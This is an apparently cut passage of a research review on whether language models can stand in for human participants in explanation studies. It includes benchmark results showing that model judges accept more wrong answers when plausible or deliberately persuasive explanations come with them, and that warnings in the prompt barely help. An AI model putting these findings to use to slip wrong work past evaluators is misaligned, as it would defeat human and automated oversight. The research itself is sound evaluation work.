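Five of the nine human outcomes were null results. Simulated participants who answered at random would also usually produce null results, so they would match about five outcomes. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues compared averages as well as significance tests, which may make their count of six matches somewhat stricter, but six is still not far above what random answers could produce.

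Simulated participants shouldn't be expected to match all nine outcomes, since a second group of people didn't either. In their second experiment, Celar and Byrne repeated the helpfulness ratings with 173 new people, and this time the preference for counterfactual explanations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). The second half of that experiment asked people whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical, and here counterfactual explanations did improve accuracy. Counting only significance, the new group matched the first on seven of nine outcomes, although half of their task was different. The simulated participants' six matches are respectable by comparison.

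The bigger problem is that the matched outcomes have little to do with explanations. The only significant effect on people's predictions was that they did better with alcohol than with unfamiliar chemicals. A model could reproduce this by using information about alcohol from its training data and ignoring the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that model judges seem to rely heavily on prior knowledge of the task in a related prediction setting. The human study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show simulation gain for people or models.

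People's preference for counterfactual explanations is a better test, but it depends on a small change in wording, roughly from "because" to "if". *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models don't react as people do when a study's materials change slightly in wording but significantly in meaning. This is a reason to expect problems when simulating experiments like this one.

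Matching significance tests is also a weaker standard than matching ratings. In the simplest case, with two groups of $n$ readers each, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the groups' average ratings and $s$ is the standard deviation within each group. With 45 readers per group, a $t$ above about 2 is significant. Suppose people give counterfactual explanations 3.9 and causal ones 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Then $t$ is about 2.6. Now suppose a model gives them 4.9 and 4.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then $t$ is about 2.4. Both studies conclude that counterfactual explanations are more helpful, but the model's preference is a fifth the size of people's and it rates nearly everything at the top of the scale. Simulated participants are also cheap, and $t$ grows with the square root of $n$, so a researcher can make almost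 any consistent preference significant by adding more of them.

Qwen 2 72B, for example, reproduced every conclusion about prediction accuracy, even though its accuracy differed noticeably from people's, especially in the unfamiliar domain.

The models may also have been trained on the human results, since they date from 2024 and Celar and Byrne published their paper in March 2023 and put the data online. A model trained on the paper might reproduce its findings without evaluating any explanations. Even the best model missed three of the results, so none can have simply reproduced them all from the paper, but Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that prior exposure could have biased the models. Simulation is meant to help researchers learn about explanations that nobody has tested on people, and success on a published study may not carry over to those. One study of two similar explanation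 types is also limited evidence about other types. Even so, *ConSim* (2025), a method for evaluating explanations with model judges, cites the study by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues as showing that simulated conclusions tend to correlate with human ones.

The rerun also left out the experiments that would have been most useful for studying misleading explanations. In their last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed the app's decisions, so an explanation might be that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. People found these explanations less helpful in the familiar domain than in the unfamiliar one, and predicted the app's decisions less accurately. The explanations accurately described how the reversed app behaved, but people seem to have rated them lower because they conflicted with what they knew about alcohol. Rerunning these experiments with models would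 show whether simulated participants reject implausible explanations and accept unfamiliar ones in the same cases as people.

Kenny and colleagues criticize the 2024 rerun because it covered a single study, its models were behind the frontier, and matching statistical effects doesn't show which of several explanations a developer should choose. Their November 2026 paper covers five human studies and 14 models, and measures how closely each model's ranking of the candidate explanations matches the human ranking. This is closer to what a developer needs, but a ranking of a few candidates is easy to get right by luck. A random order of three candidates is correct one time in six. The paper reports its correlations with bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data.

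### Ratings compared one by one

Other researchers have compared model and human ratings of individual explanations. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. Two automatic methods extracted the passages that supported each prediction, and a legal expert picked out passages by hand for comparison. A second expert read only these passages, in three sets for each of ten cases, and judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one. Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Gemma 2 27B then made the same judgements.

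The best agreement with the expert was a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, for Llama on sufficiency. The other 17 combinations of model, question and prompt scored between −0.23 and 0.30. With only 30 documents, the 95% interval around the best result runs from 0.05 to 0.71, or from almost no agreement to quite strong agreement. Only two of the 18 intervals lie entirely above zero.

All of these figures depend on one expert's judgement, so they can't be compared with the level of agreement between experts on the same task. The closest comparison comes from the training phase, in which several experts labelled single passages from other cases. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters, was 0.73 for one extraction method and 0.53 for the other. This suggests that experts agree with one another more than these models agree with an expert, although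 the tasks differed.

The researchers also tried giving the models examples of the expert's judgements, with either the expert's original comments or a polished version of them. The kappas for sufficiency show what happened with two of the models:

| Prompt | Gemma and expert | Mixtral and expert | Gemma and Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Examples with original comments | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
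| Examples with polished comments | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.87 |

With polished comments, the two models agreed with each other almost perfectly, but neither agreed with the expert much more than Mixtral had without any examples. The models' agreement with each other was therefore a poor sign of their accuracy.

A model and the expert sometimes gave the same verdict for different reasons, which kappa still counts as agreement. For one case, an extraction method produced 25 fragments such as "000 . 8 . on 28", which the expert dismissed as random words. All three models also judged that the fragments didn't support a violation. But Gemma's reason, when it was given no examples, was that they described a property dispute and eviction proceedings, which it didn't consider interference with private or family life.

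Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) used far more human raters in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They wrote 30 scenarios with counterfactual explanations of varying quality and recruited 206 people to rate each one on eight criteria, including feasibility, completeness and trust. After removing ten unreliable participants, they averaged the ratings and sorted the averages into low, medium and high. A model then had to predict the category, which guessing would get right 33% of the time.

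Without extra training, the best model was right 63% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama models on part of the human ratings, and accuracy on the rest rose to as much as 85%. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the training data included ratings of the same scenarios on other criteria, and ratings on most criteria were correlated. When the researchers held out six whole scenarios, the best fine-tuned model scored 81%, still a large improvement over 59%.

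The improvement didn't extend to trust, which here meant believing that the suggested changes would work. On the held-out scenarios, the best model predicted people's trust correctly 50% of the time both before and after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, because each criterion had only six test items, but trust is the rating that matters most for misleading explanations. Accuracy on understandability reached 100%, but understandability was much easier to predict because the researchers had made every explanation clear and no scenario's average fell in the low category.

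Average ratings also hide differences between people. Domnich and colleagues fine-tuned a model separately on each of four participants, chosen to represent different patterns of answers. Accuracy reached about 90% for three of them but only 66% for the fourth.

Similar differences appear with explanations of why a system recommended a product or a film. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that people disagreed with each other substantially more than model judges did, so a panel of models would make opinion look more uniform than it is. Larger models were generally closer to people. Both people and models rated longer explanations higher, with correlations of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. But changing the goal stated in a prompt had a moderate effect on the models' ratings of perceived understanding and no significant effect on people's,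 so a study that used only simulated participants would have reported an effect that the human data don't support.

### Simulated participants in other fields

Some of these problems also appear when models stand in for people in tasks unrelated to explanations. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer-service agent that helps shoppers change or return orders. Developers usually test such agents on simulated customers. When the researchers kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate varied from 67% to 76%. The choice of model also affected the result in the rerun of the alcohol experiment.

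They then recruited people from four countries to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With US participants, the agent's success rate differed from the simulated rate by an average of 15 points across difficulty levels. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 31% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people 39% of the time. Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed five times out of five, and some of those failures were probably bad luck, but this can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The mismatch was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (12 points), so simulated participants may represent some groups of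 readers much worse than others.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, came closer to rerunning a whole experiment. They tested two methods for an AI system to learn a user's writing style from the user's edits to its summaries. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods beat a baseline that learned nothing after a single edit. With 30 people, one method brought no significant improvement as they made more edits. The other did, but the researchers discount that result because participants in that group seemed to be only deleting sentences, perhaps out of fatigue. They conclude, contrary to the simulation, that neither method was worth using.

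The contradiction depends partly on that decision to discount a significant result. The researchers also excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, which left a small human sample. Their comparison of the edited texts is more convincing. When writing for children, GPT-4o produced summaries averaging 157 tokens (words or parts of words), against 88 for people, and its style was more extreme and more consistent. This made its preferences easier to learn and probably exaggerated the benefit of both methods. Explanation studies could have the same problem, because a person might only skim the explanation by the sixteenth case, while a model doesn't tire of reading.

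Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, use simulated participants to find ambiguous survey questions. Their system gives a draft questionnaire to 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds and looks for questions that they interpret differently. This doesn't require the simulated participants to answer as people would. The researchers argue that a question with several incompatible readings is defective, regardless of who came up with them.

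They compared the system's criticisms of one questionnaire with those from a six-person pilot and from a language model that saw the questionnaire but ran no simulation. On a quality scale from 0 to 3, the system's criticisms averaged 2.44, those from the model without simulation 2.31, and those from the pilot 1.53, with only two of the six people offering any. The system also found 49 serious problems that the model without simulation missed, and missed 11 that the model found. Some of this advantage may come from the system's use of a newer version of Claude to write its criticisms, rather than from simulation. The raters were also four of the paper's authors.

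Twelve researchers then tried the system on their own studies. One was surveying women in Ethiopia about digital finance. The system flagged that respondents who said they owned no phone would later be asked whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. The researcher had already found similar problems during fieldwork.

A pilot like this could help with studies of explanations, where the questions are often vague. Some readers might take "This explanation was helpful" to mean that it helped them predict the app's answers, while others might take it to mean that it taught them something about alcohol limits. If simulated participants read the question in both ways, a researcher could reword it before paying anyone to answer it.

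## Experiments on whether plausible explanations sway model judges

JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), a benchmark Cai and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how much an explanation affects a model's verdict by varying only the explanation. Rerunning a human study does not measure this effect, but it does show whether simulated participants reach the same conclusions as people.

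### The same answer with and without an explanation

JUPE tests 14 model judges that can read images as well as text. Eight are open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and six are proprietary models from Google and OpenAI. Each judge sees an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rates the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The questions cover medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there.

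The target model, GPT-5.4 mini, answered 84 of the 180 questions in the main set correctly and 96 incorrectly. The judges saw each answer in three conditions: alone, with the chain of thought that GPT-5.4 mini had written along with it, and with a plain justification. The justification is a post-hoc explanation of 80 to 100 words that the model wrote when asked why this was the answer. For one chart, the model wrote that Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's ends just above it, so Ethiopia has the second-lowest GDP per person. Nothing in this justification looks like an attempt to persuade. In a further condition, the model rewrote its chains of thought using deliberately persuasive techniques.

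These are the average rates for the 14 judges, with two control conditions in the last rows:

| What the judge saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive text | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Chain of thought for another item | 74.5% | 54.0% |

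Rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.7 points with a plain justification, 13.8 points with a chain of thought, and 12.5 points with deliberate persuasion. Ordinary explanations of wrong answers therefore misled these judges about as much as deliberate attempts to persuade them. The more rhetorical persuasion techniques had no larger effect than the drier ones.

Even without an explanation, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers, partly because Cai and colleagues set the judges' reasoning to the lowest level available. GPT-5.4 had solved every one of these questions with extended thinking when the researchers were choosing them, but as a judge it answered only 58.9% correctly.

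Explanations also swayed judges that had been confident. Of the wrong answers a judge had called definitely incorrect, it accepted 36% to 39% when they came with a plausible explanation, and called 23% definitely correct. Some of these reversals are noise, because with generic text, judges also accepted 10% of such answers and called 7% definitely correct.

Persuasive explanations swayed the judges less on questions they could answer themselves. In a separate set of 70 easy questions, GPT-5.4 mini deliberately wrote wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions correctly, and they rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one. That drop is about half the size of the one in the main set, although the wrong answers in the two sets were also produced differently. As a judge, GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the easy questions correctly but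 still rejected 7 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers when they came with a persuasive explanation.

### A lower bar for acceptance

The judges also rejected fewer correct answers when given explanations, by 10.7 points with plain justifications and 11.6 points with chains of thought. So they might have become more willing to accept answers in general without getting worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

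Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of how correct it is. Correct answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The judge accepts every answer whose impression lies above some threshold. Discriminability, written $d'$, is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Cai and colleagues compute both from the rejection rates:

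$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\right]$$

Here $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, and $R_c$ is the share of correct answers it rejects. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher $d'$ means the judge is better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower $c$ means it accepts answers more readily.

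Without an explanation, the average judge rejected 42.4% of wrong answers ($z$ = −0.192) and 23.3% of correct ones ($z$ = −0.729), which gives a criterion of −0.46 and a discriminability of 0.54. With a chain of thought, the judge rejected 28.6% of wrong answers ($z$ = −0.565) and 11.7% of correct ones ($z$ = −1.190), which gives a criterion of −0.88 and a discriminability of 0.63. The criterion shifted substantially towards acceptance, while discriminability hardly changed and if anything rose.

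Cai and colleagues also did this calculation for each judge separately and found the same pattern. With chains of thought, the criterion fell by 0.45 on average (95% interval 0.36 to 0.56). Discriminability rose by 0.09, but the interval (−0.10 to +0.31) is consistent with anything from a small loss to a fairly large improvement.

A researcher who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss a shift like this. With chains of thought, the average judge correctly rejected about 13 fewer of the 96 wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10 fewer of the 84 correct ones, so its accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3%. On a test set with mostly correct answers, explanations would have seemed to improve the judges' accuracy.

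The same arithmetic changes the interpretation of an earlier experiment, from April 2026. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave ten judges short answers to factual and mathematical questions, with or without the long chain of thought that the target model had written before answering. The judges had to say "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The small model Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of one set of factual questions correctly. When it judged its own answers to these questions, it accepted 57.8% without the reasoning and 88.0% with it.

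By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%, and the share of its verdicts that were correct rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues take results like this as a sign that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence. In one supporting example, Qwen3-8B was asked when Toyota first came to the United States and incorrectly answered 1958. Its reasoning mentions that some sources might give 1957, the correct year, which gives a judge good reason to doubt the answer.

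But the reported figures also imply that Claude's acceptance of correct answers fell from about 91% to 56%. When more than three quarters of the answers are wrong, a judge can raise its accuracy just by rejecting more of everything. Claude became stricter with the reasoning, but its discriminability, by the formula above, was about 1.6 with the reasoning and 1.9 without it, so there is no sign that it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

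The results were much worse when the answers and the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model that got 46.4% of the factual questions right. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers. Converted to shares of the wrong and the correct answers, the figures for two strong judges are:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|
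| GPT-4o | 17%, then 87% with reasoning | 94%, then 97% | 2.5, then 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12%, then 63% with reasoning | 92%, then 78% | 2.6, then 0.4 |

Here the judges lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so JUPE's finding that explanations make judges more willing to accept answers without harming discrimination doesn't hold in general. A likely reason is that JUPE's judges had little discrimination to lose, with a $d'$ of about 0.5, whereas GPT-4o and Claude could answer many of the questions correctly on their own but followed DeepSeek's reasoning instead. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's chains of thought look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

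GPT-4o was much harder to mislead on mathematics, where it could check the steps. On a set of competition problems with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers from Qwen3-8B, it accepted one wrong answer when it did not see the reasoning and six when it did. The weak judges lacked this ability to check the steps, and Qwen3-8B accepted about half of wrong answers without the reasoning and 84% with it. Altered reasoning text can also mislead judges that assess the work of AI agents.

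### Whether any text will do

A judge might accept more answers simply because an answer with accompanying text looks more complete. JUPE tests this with two controls. One gives the judge generic text that opens with a claim to have examined the image carefully, then mentions key visual elements and contextual clues without naming any. The other gives the judge a chain of thought from a different item in the same field, so a question about GDP might come with a paragraph about Tajikistan's share of the total disease burden.

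Generic text made the judges very slightly stricter, raising the criterion by 0.08. The mismatched text made all 14 of them much stricter, raising the criterion by 0.95 on average, and they rejected more than half of the correct answers. So text sways these judges toward accepting an answer only if it supports that particular answer.

Four people rated a sample of the explanations and agreed with the model judges about which texts make sense. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the chains of thought and persuasive texts about 4.5 for coherence and the two controls about 1.9. But they didn't judge the answers with and without explanations, so JUPE can't show whether explanations sway people as much as they sway models.

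Tu and colleagues found that model judges were similarly sensitive to irrelevant text. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning of the reasoning, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. Making the statements false had no consistent further effect. The researchers describe this as an effect of fluency, but each inserted sentence is fluent, so the judges were probably responding to the sentences' irrelevance to the question.

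Supporting explanations swayed judges even when Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blank ones. In this test, 11 judges rejected 59.9% of wrong answers without an explanation and 34.4% with a chain of thought. For correct answers, the rates were 54.3% and 26.0%. Relying on the explanation isn't clearly a mistake here, since a judge that can't see a picture has some reason to trust a description of it, but in JUPE's main test the judges could see the picture.

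An experiment from May 2026 seems to contradict the result with mismatched text. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied explanations of an ordinary forecasting program, which predicts a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. They used SHAP, a feature attribution method that divides each forecast among the inputs so that the parts add up:

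$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the forecast, $\phi_0$ is a base value close to average use, and $\phi_i$ is the contribution of input $i$. For one week in November 2009, the base value was 177.4 kilowatt-hours. The time of year added 24.0, electricity use in two earlier weeks subtracted 13.5 and 11.8, and smaller contributions brought the forecast to 175.4. GPT-4o turned these numbers into a few bullet points for a lay reader and, at the end, advised that one could reasonably trust the forecast to within 25 kilowatt-hours. The household used 208.2, 33 more than the forecast.

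GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also judged them, under a prompt that gave them the role of someone with a limited background in machine learning and statistics. They made 2,730 judgements about 60 weeks of forecasts. In four of the five experiments, the explanations brought no significant gain in accuracy:

| Task for the judge | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
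|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the experiment with a mismatched control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when the inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |

The judges had the SHAP values in both conditions, so the explanations mostly restated in words the numbers they already had. Fluent rewriting had barely helped prediction in Hong and Roth's experiments either. The results still don't rule out a moderate benefit, since the explanation in the third task could have multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by anywhere from 0.79 to 2.37. The small drop in the first task seems to come from replies that the researchers couldn't parse, which were more common with explanations and nearly always counted as wrong.

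In the second experiment, some judges saw an explanation written for a different week. The judges rated their confidence from 1 to 5, averaging 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raises confidence, whatever the text says.

The evidence for that is fairly thin. The rise with mismatched explanations narrowly misses significance (p = 0.051), and the two judges behaved differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the right explanation but only to 3.71 with the mismatched one, which suggests that the content affected its confidence. GPT-4o's confidence stayed at 4.00 with the right explanation and rose to 4.09 with the wrong one. Still, mismatched text didn't lower either judge's confidence, whereas in JUPE it led to large-scale rejection.

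JUPE measures whether the judge accepts someone else's answer, while Lukassen and colleagues measure how confident the judge is in its own. A judge can confidently reject an answer, so mismatched text could lower acceptance and raise confidence at the same time.

The mismatched texts also differed. In JUPE they were easy to spot because they described another image and supported another answer. Much of a mismatched electricity explanation was probably still true, because all the electricity explanations concerned the same household and forecasting program and gave the same average error for the program.

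The wording and order of the questions can affect a judge's ratings as much as the explanation does. The judges in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* rated each explanation's overall quality right after rating whether its advice would work. These quality ratings separated working advice from useless advice well (AUROC 0.84 to 0.95), but the same judges' ratings of whether the reasons were true barely separated the two. The quality ratings might have been much less informative if the prompt had not also asked about the advice.

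### Stronger judges and warnings

JUPE's averages combine judges with very different results. The rate at which open-weight models rejected wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points, and in the worst case, Qwen3-VL-2B with plain justifications, it fell from 66.7% to 27.1%. For four of the six proprietary models, the rate fell by between 4 and 13 points.

The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 67.7% of wrong answers with plain justifications, up from 61.5% without them. Its criterion shifted by almost the same small amount with every kind of supporting explanation and with the generic text, so it seems to have reacted slightly to the presence of text and hardly at all to its content. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with discriminability rising by 0.50 with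 plain justifications. But discriminability also rose by 0.29 with generic text that contains no information about the image, so the explanations can't account for all of the improvement.

Cai and colleagues then tested 12 of the judges on 120 questions about objects in everyday photographs. On average, the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain justification. The rate fell to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer, even though the box shows only where the object is, not whether it is the right one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate again changed little, from 92.5% without an explanation to 90.8% with a plain justification. GPT-5.6 Luna had done better with explanations in the main set but did slightly worse with them here, falling from 75.0% to 70.8%, so a judge that resists explanations on one set of questions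 may not resist them on another.

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the judge's instructions. Cai and colleagues tried five such sentences with ten judges and persuasive explanations:

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added sentence | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
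| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The warnings had almost no effect. Asking the judge to be conservative helped most, but it recovered only 6 of the 16 points lost to the explanations. The effect varied a lot between models. Gemma 3-12B's rate of rejecting wrong answers rose from 25.8% to 48.5%, higher than its rate without an explanation, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell by a point.

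Even Gemma's improvement came with a rise in its rejection of correct answers, from 9.8% to 24.8%. Its discriminability is about 0.64 both with and without the added sentence. The instruction made Gemma stricter again, as the wording would suggest, but no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. This added strictness may be good enough if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one.

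Having the judges reason before their verdict didn't solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues tried this with six open-weight models and converted the verdicts to a scale from 0 to 100. Plain justifications raised the average rating of wrong answers from 55.5 to 69.6 when the judges answered directly, and from 61.9 to 73.4 when they reasoned first. The increase was a little smaller with reasoning, but the final ratings were higher. Combining the explanation and the answer in a single block of text produced a larger increase of 22.7 points. Many chatbot replies have this format, so JUPE's main results may understate the effect in ordinary use.

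### A wrong answer is different from an unfaithful explanation

The main limitation of these experiments is that they mostly test explanations of wrong answers or poor predictions. JUPE and the experiments by Tu and colleagues record whether each answer is correct, not whether the explanation is faithful, and a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation.

For example, one of the factual questions asks who the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns" is. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly, but Qwen3-8B answered Amanda Kessel, and its reasoning described her as a fan with a connection to the band. That is a poor account of the video, but it may be an accurate record of how Qwen3-8B arrived at the name. A judge should therefore reject the answer but might be right to call the explanation faithful.

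A model can also give a correct answer for one reason and explain it with another. JUPE would count accepting that answer as a success, although a judge that believed the explanation would be wrong about why the model gave the answer. So part of the drop in rejected correct answers, which looks like a benefit of explanations, may come from judges believing unfaithful ones.

The last experiment by Lukassen and colleagues gives an example of a faithful explanation that misleads. They changed the household's recorded electricity use to make it implausibly low in cold weeks and implausibly high in warm ones, then ran the forecasting program on the altered data. The language models wrote new explanations that correctly described how the program had used this data. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable.

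The judges recognised 30% of the altered cases as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one. This drop was the study's only significant effect on accuracy. On unaltered weeks, they correctly called the forecast reliable 95.0% of the time without an explanation and 98.3% with one. If "unreliable" is treated as a rejection, the formulas from JUPE give a discriminability of about 1.1 in both conditions and a criterion that falls from about −1.1 without an explanation to −1.6 with one. These figures are rough, because the judges made only ten mistakes on unaltered weeks, but they suggest that, as in JUPE, the explanations made the judges more willing to call any forecast reliable.

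Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the language models described the odd contributions as if they made sense, instead of pointing out that a household doesn't normally use so little electricity in winter. The instructions may have contributed to this. The models had to explain how much the reader could trust the forecast, and the only figures they were given for this were the program's average errors on normal data. An explanation could therefore describe the calculation correctly and still offer reassurance that no longer applied. If the judges had been asked whether these explanations described the program's calculation correctly, the right answer would have been yes, even though the forecasts were not worth trusting.

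## Whether people are swayed by the same explanations

Plausible explanations make most model judges more willing to accept an answer, even a wrong one. If people react the same way, a researcher can still use such a judge to predict how readers will respond. Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* by showing people and 17 language models the same arguments about everyday questions and measuring how much each group's ratings changed.

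### The same arguments shown to people and models

Palta and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from two tests of common sense, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and used the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one argument in favour and one against, each up to two sentences long. People and models rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from models. They analysed the eight OpenAI models separately, in case these models favoured text written by GPT-4o.

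These are the changes from ratings made without any argument, averaged here over the two tests:

| Argument shown | Answer | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | Correct | −0.35 | +0.26 | +0.37 |
| For | Wrong | +0.46 | +0.96 | +0.87 |
| Against | Correct | −1.24 | −1.72 | −1.15 |
| Against | Wrong | −0.47 | −0.75 | −0.46 |
| Both | Correct | −0.70 | −0.57 | −0.34 |
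| Both | Wrong | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.26 |

An argument for a wrong answer raised the models' ratings about twice as much as people's. All three groups' ratings of these answers started between 2.2 and 2.5, so the models' larger increase wasn't simply due to starting lower.

People rated correct answers lower after reading an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that people took an argument that something obvious is "plausible" as a hint that it is no more than plausible. Because of this drop, people did no better than the models at keeping their ratings of right and wrong answers apart. People rated correct answers 1.85 points above wrong ones without arguments, but only 1.04 points above with supporting arguments. The models rated both correct and wrong answers higher with supporting arguments, but their gap also shrank, from 1.90 to 1.20 points for OpenAI models and from 1.16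 to 0.66 for the others.

The human figures are less reliable than the models' because the human ratings without arguments came from different people, in a 2024 study. Both people and models had instructions to take the argument into account, which probably increased the shift for both.

Palta and colleagues don't report how strongly shifts in people's ratings correlate with shifts in the OpenAI models' ratings across items, but their counts show the minimum share of answers on which the two differed. On Social IQA, supporting arguments lowered people's average rating for 22% of answers and the models' for only 2%, so on at least 20% of answers, people's rating fell and the models' did not. With arguments against CommonsenseQA answers, the models' ratings fell for 74% of answers and people's for 33%, so the two differed on at least 41%.

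In one published example, Quinn has moved house for a new job, and the question is what he will want to do next. The wrong answer is "reload his things", which GPT-4o defended as part of unpacking. People's rating fell by 1.2 points, while the ratings from both groups of models rose by 1. Some of these mismatches must be noise, since each human rating averages only five people's scores. But people and models are clearly more similar in their averages than on single answers.

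Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared people and models on many more individual items, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changed their mind. They matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, and asked eight models to play the original poster and decide whether each reply had changed their view.

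Cohen's kappa between the models and the real posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models were wrong on 41% to 46% of replies, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But each label records one person's reaction, and a second person might not have agreed with the poster much more often than the models did. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters. This could mean that models share preferences in arguments that people lack, or just that individual posters are hard to predict.

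There is some evidence that people and models are persuaded by different things. Replies that introduced new vocabulary were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models, which preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model judge's scores for interpretations of quoted remarks. The judge gave top marks to some interpretations that echoed the topic of the remark but that people found thin. It also marked down inferences that the remark didn't state explicitly, even though people endorsed them. If model judges generally reward overlap with the source text, they may favour explanations that restate the question.

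### Explanations of an AI system's answers

None of those arguments explained an AI system's answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations of AI answers, but only on people. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow a technical explanation, but most probably couldn't solve the problems, which came from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four correct and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly accepted or rejected.

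The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | Not asked |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Post-hoc explanation of why the answer is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
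| Post-hoc arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

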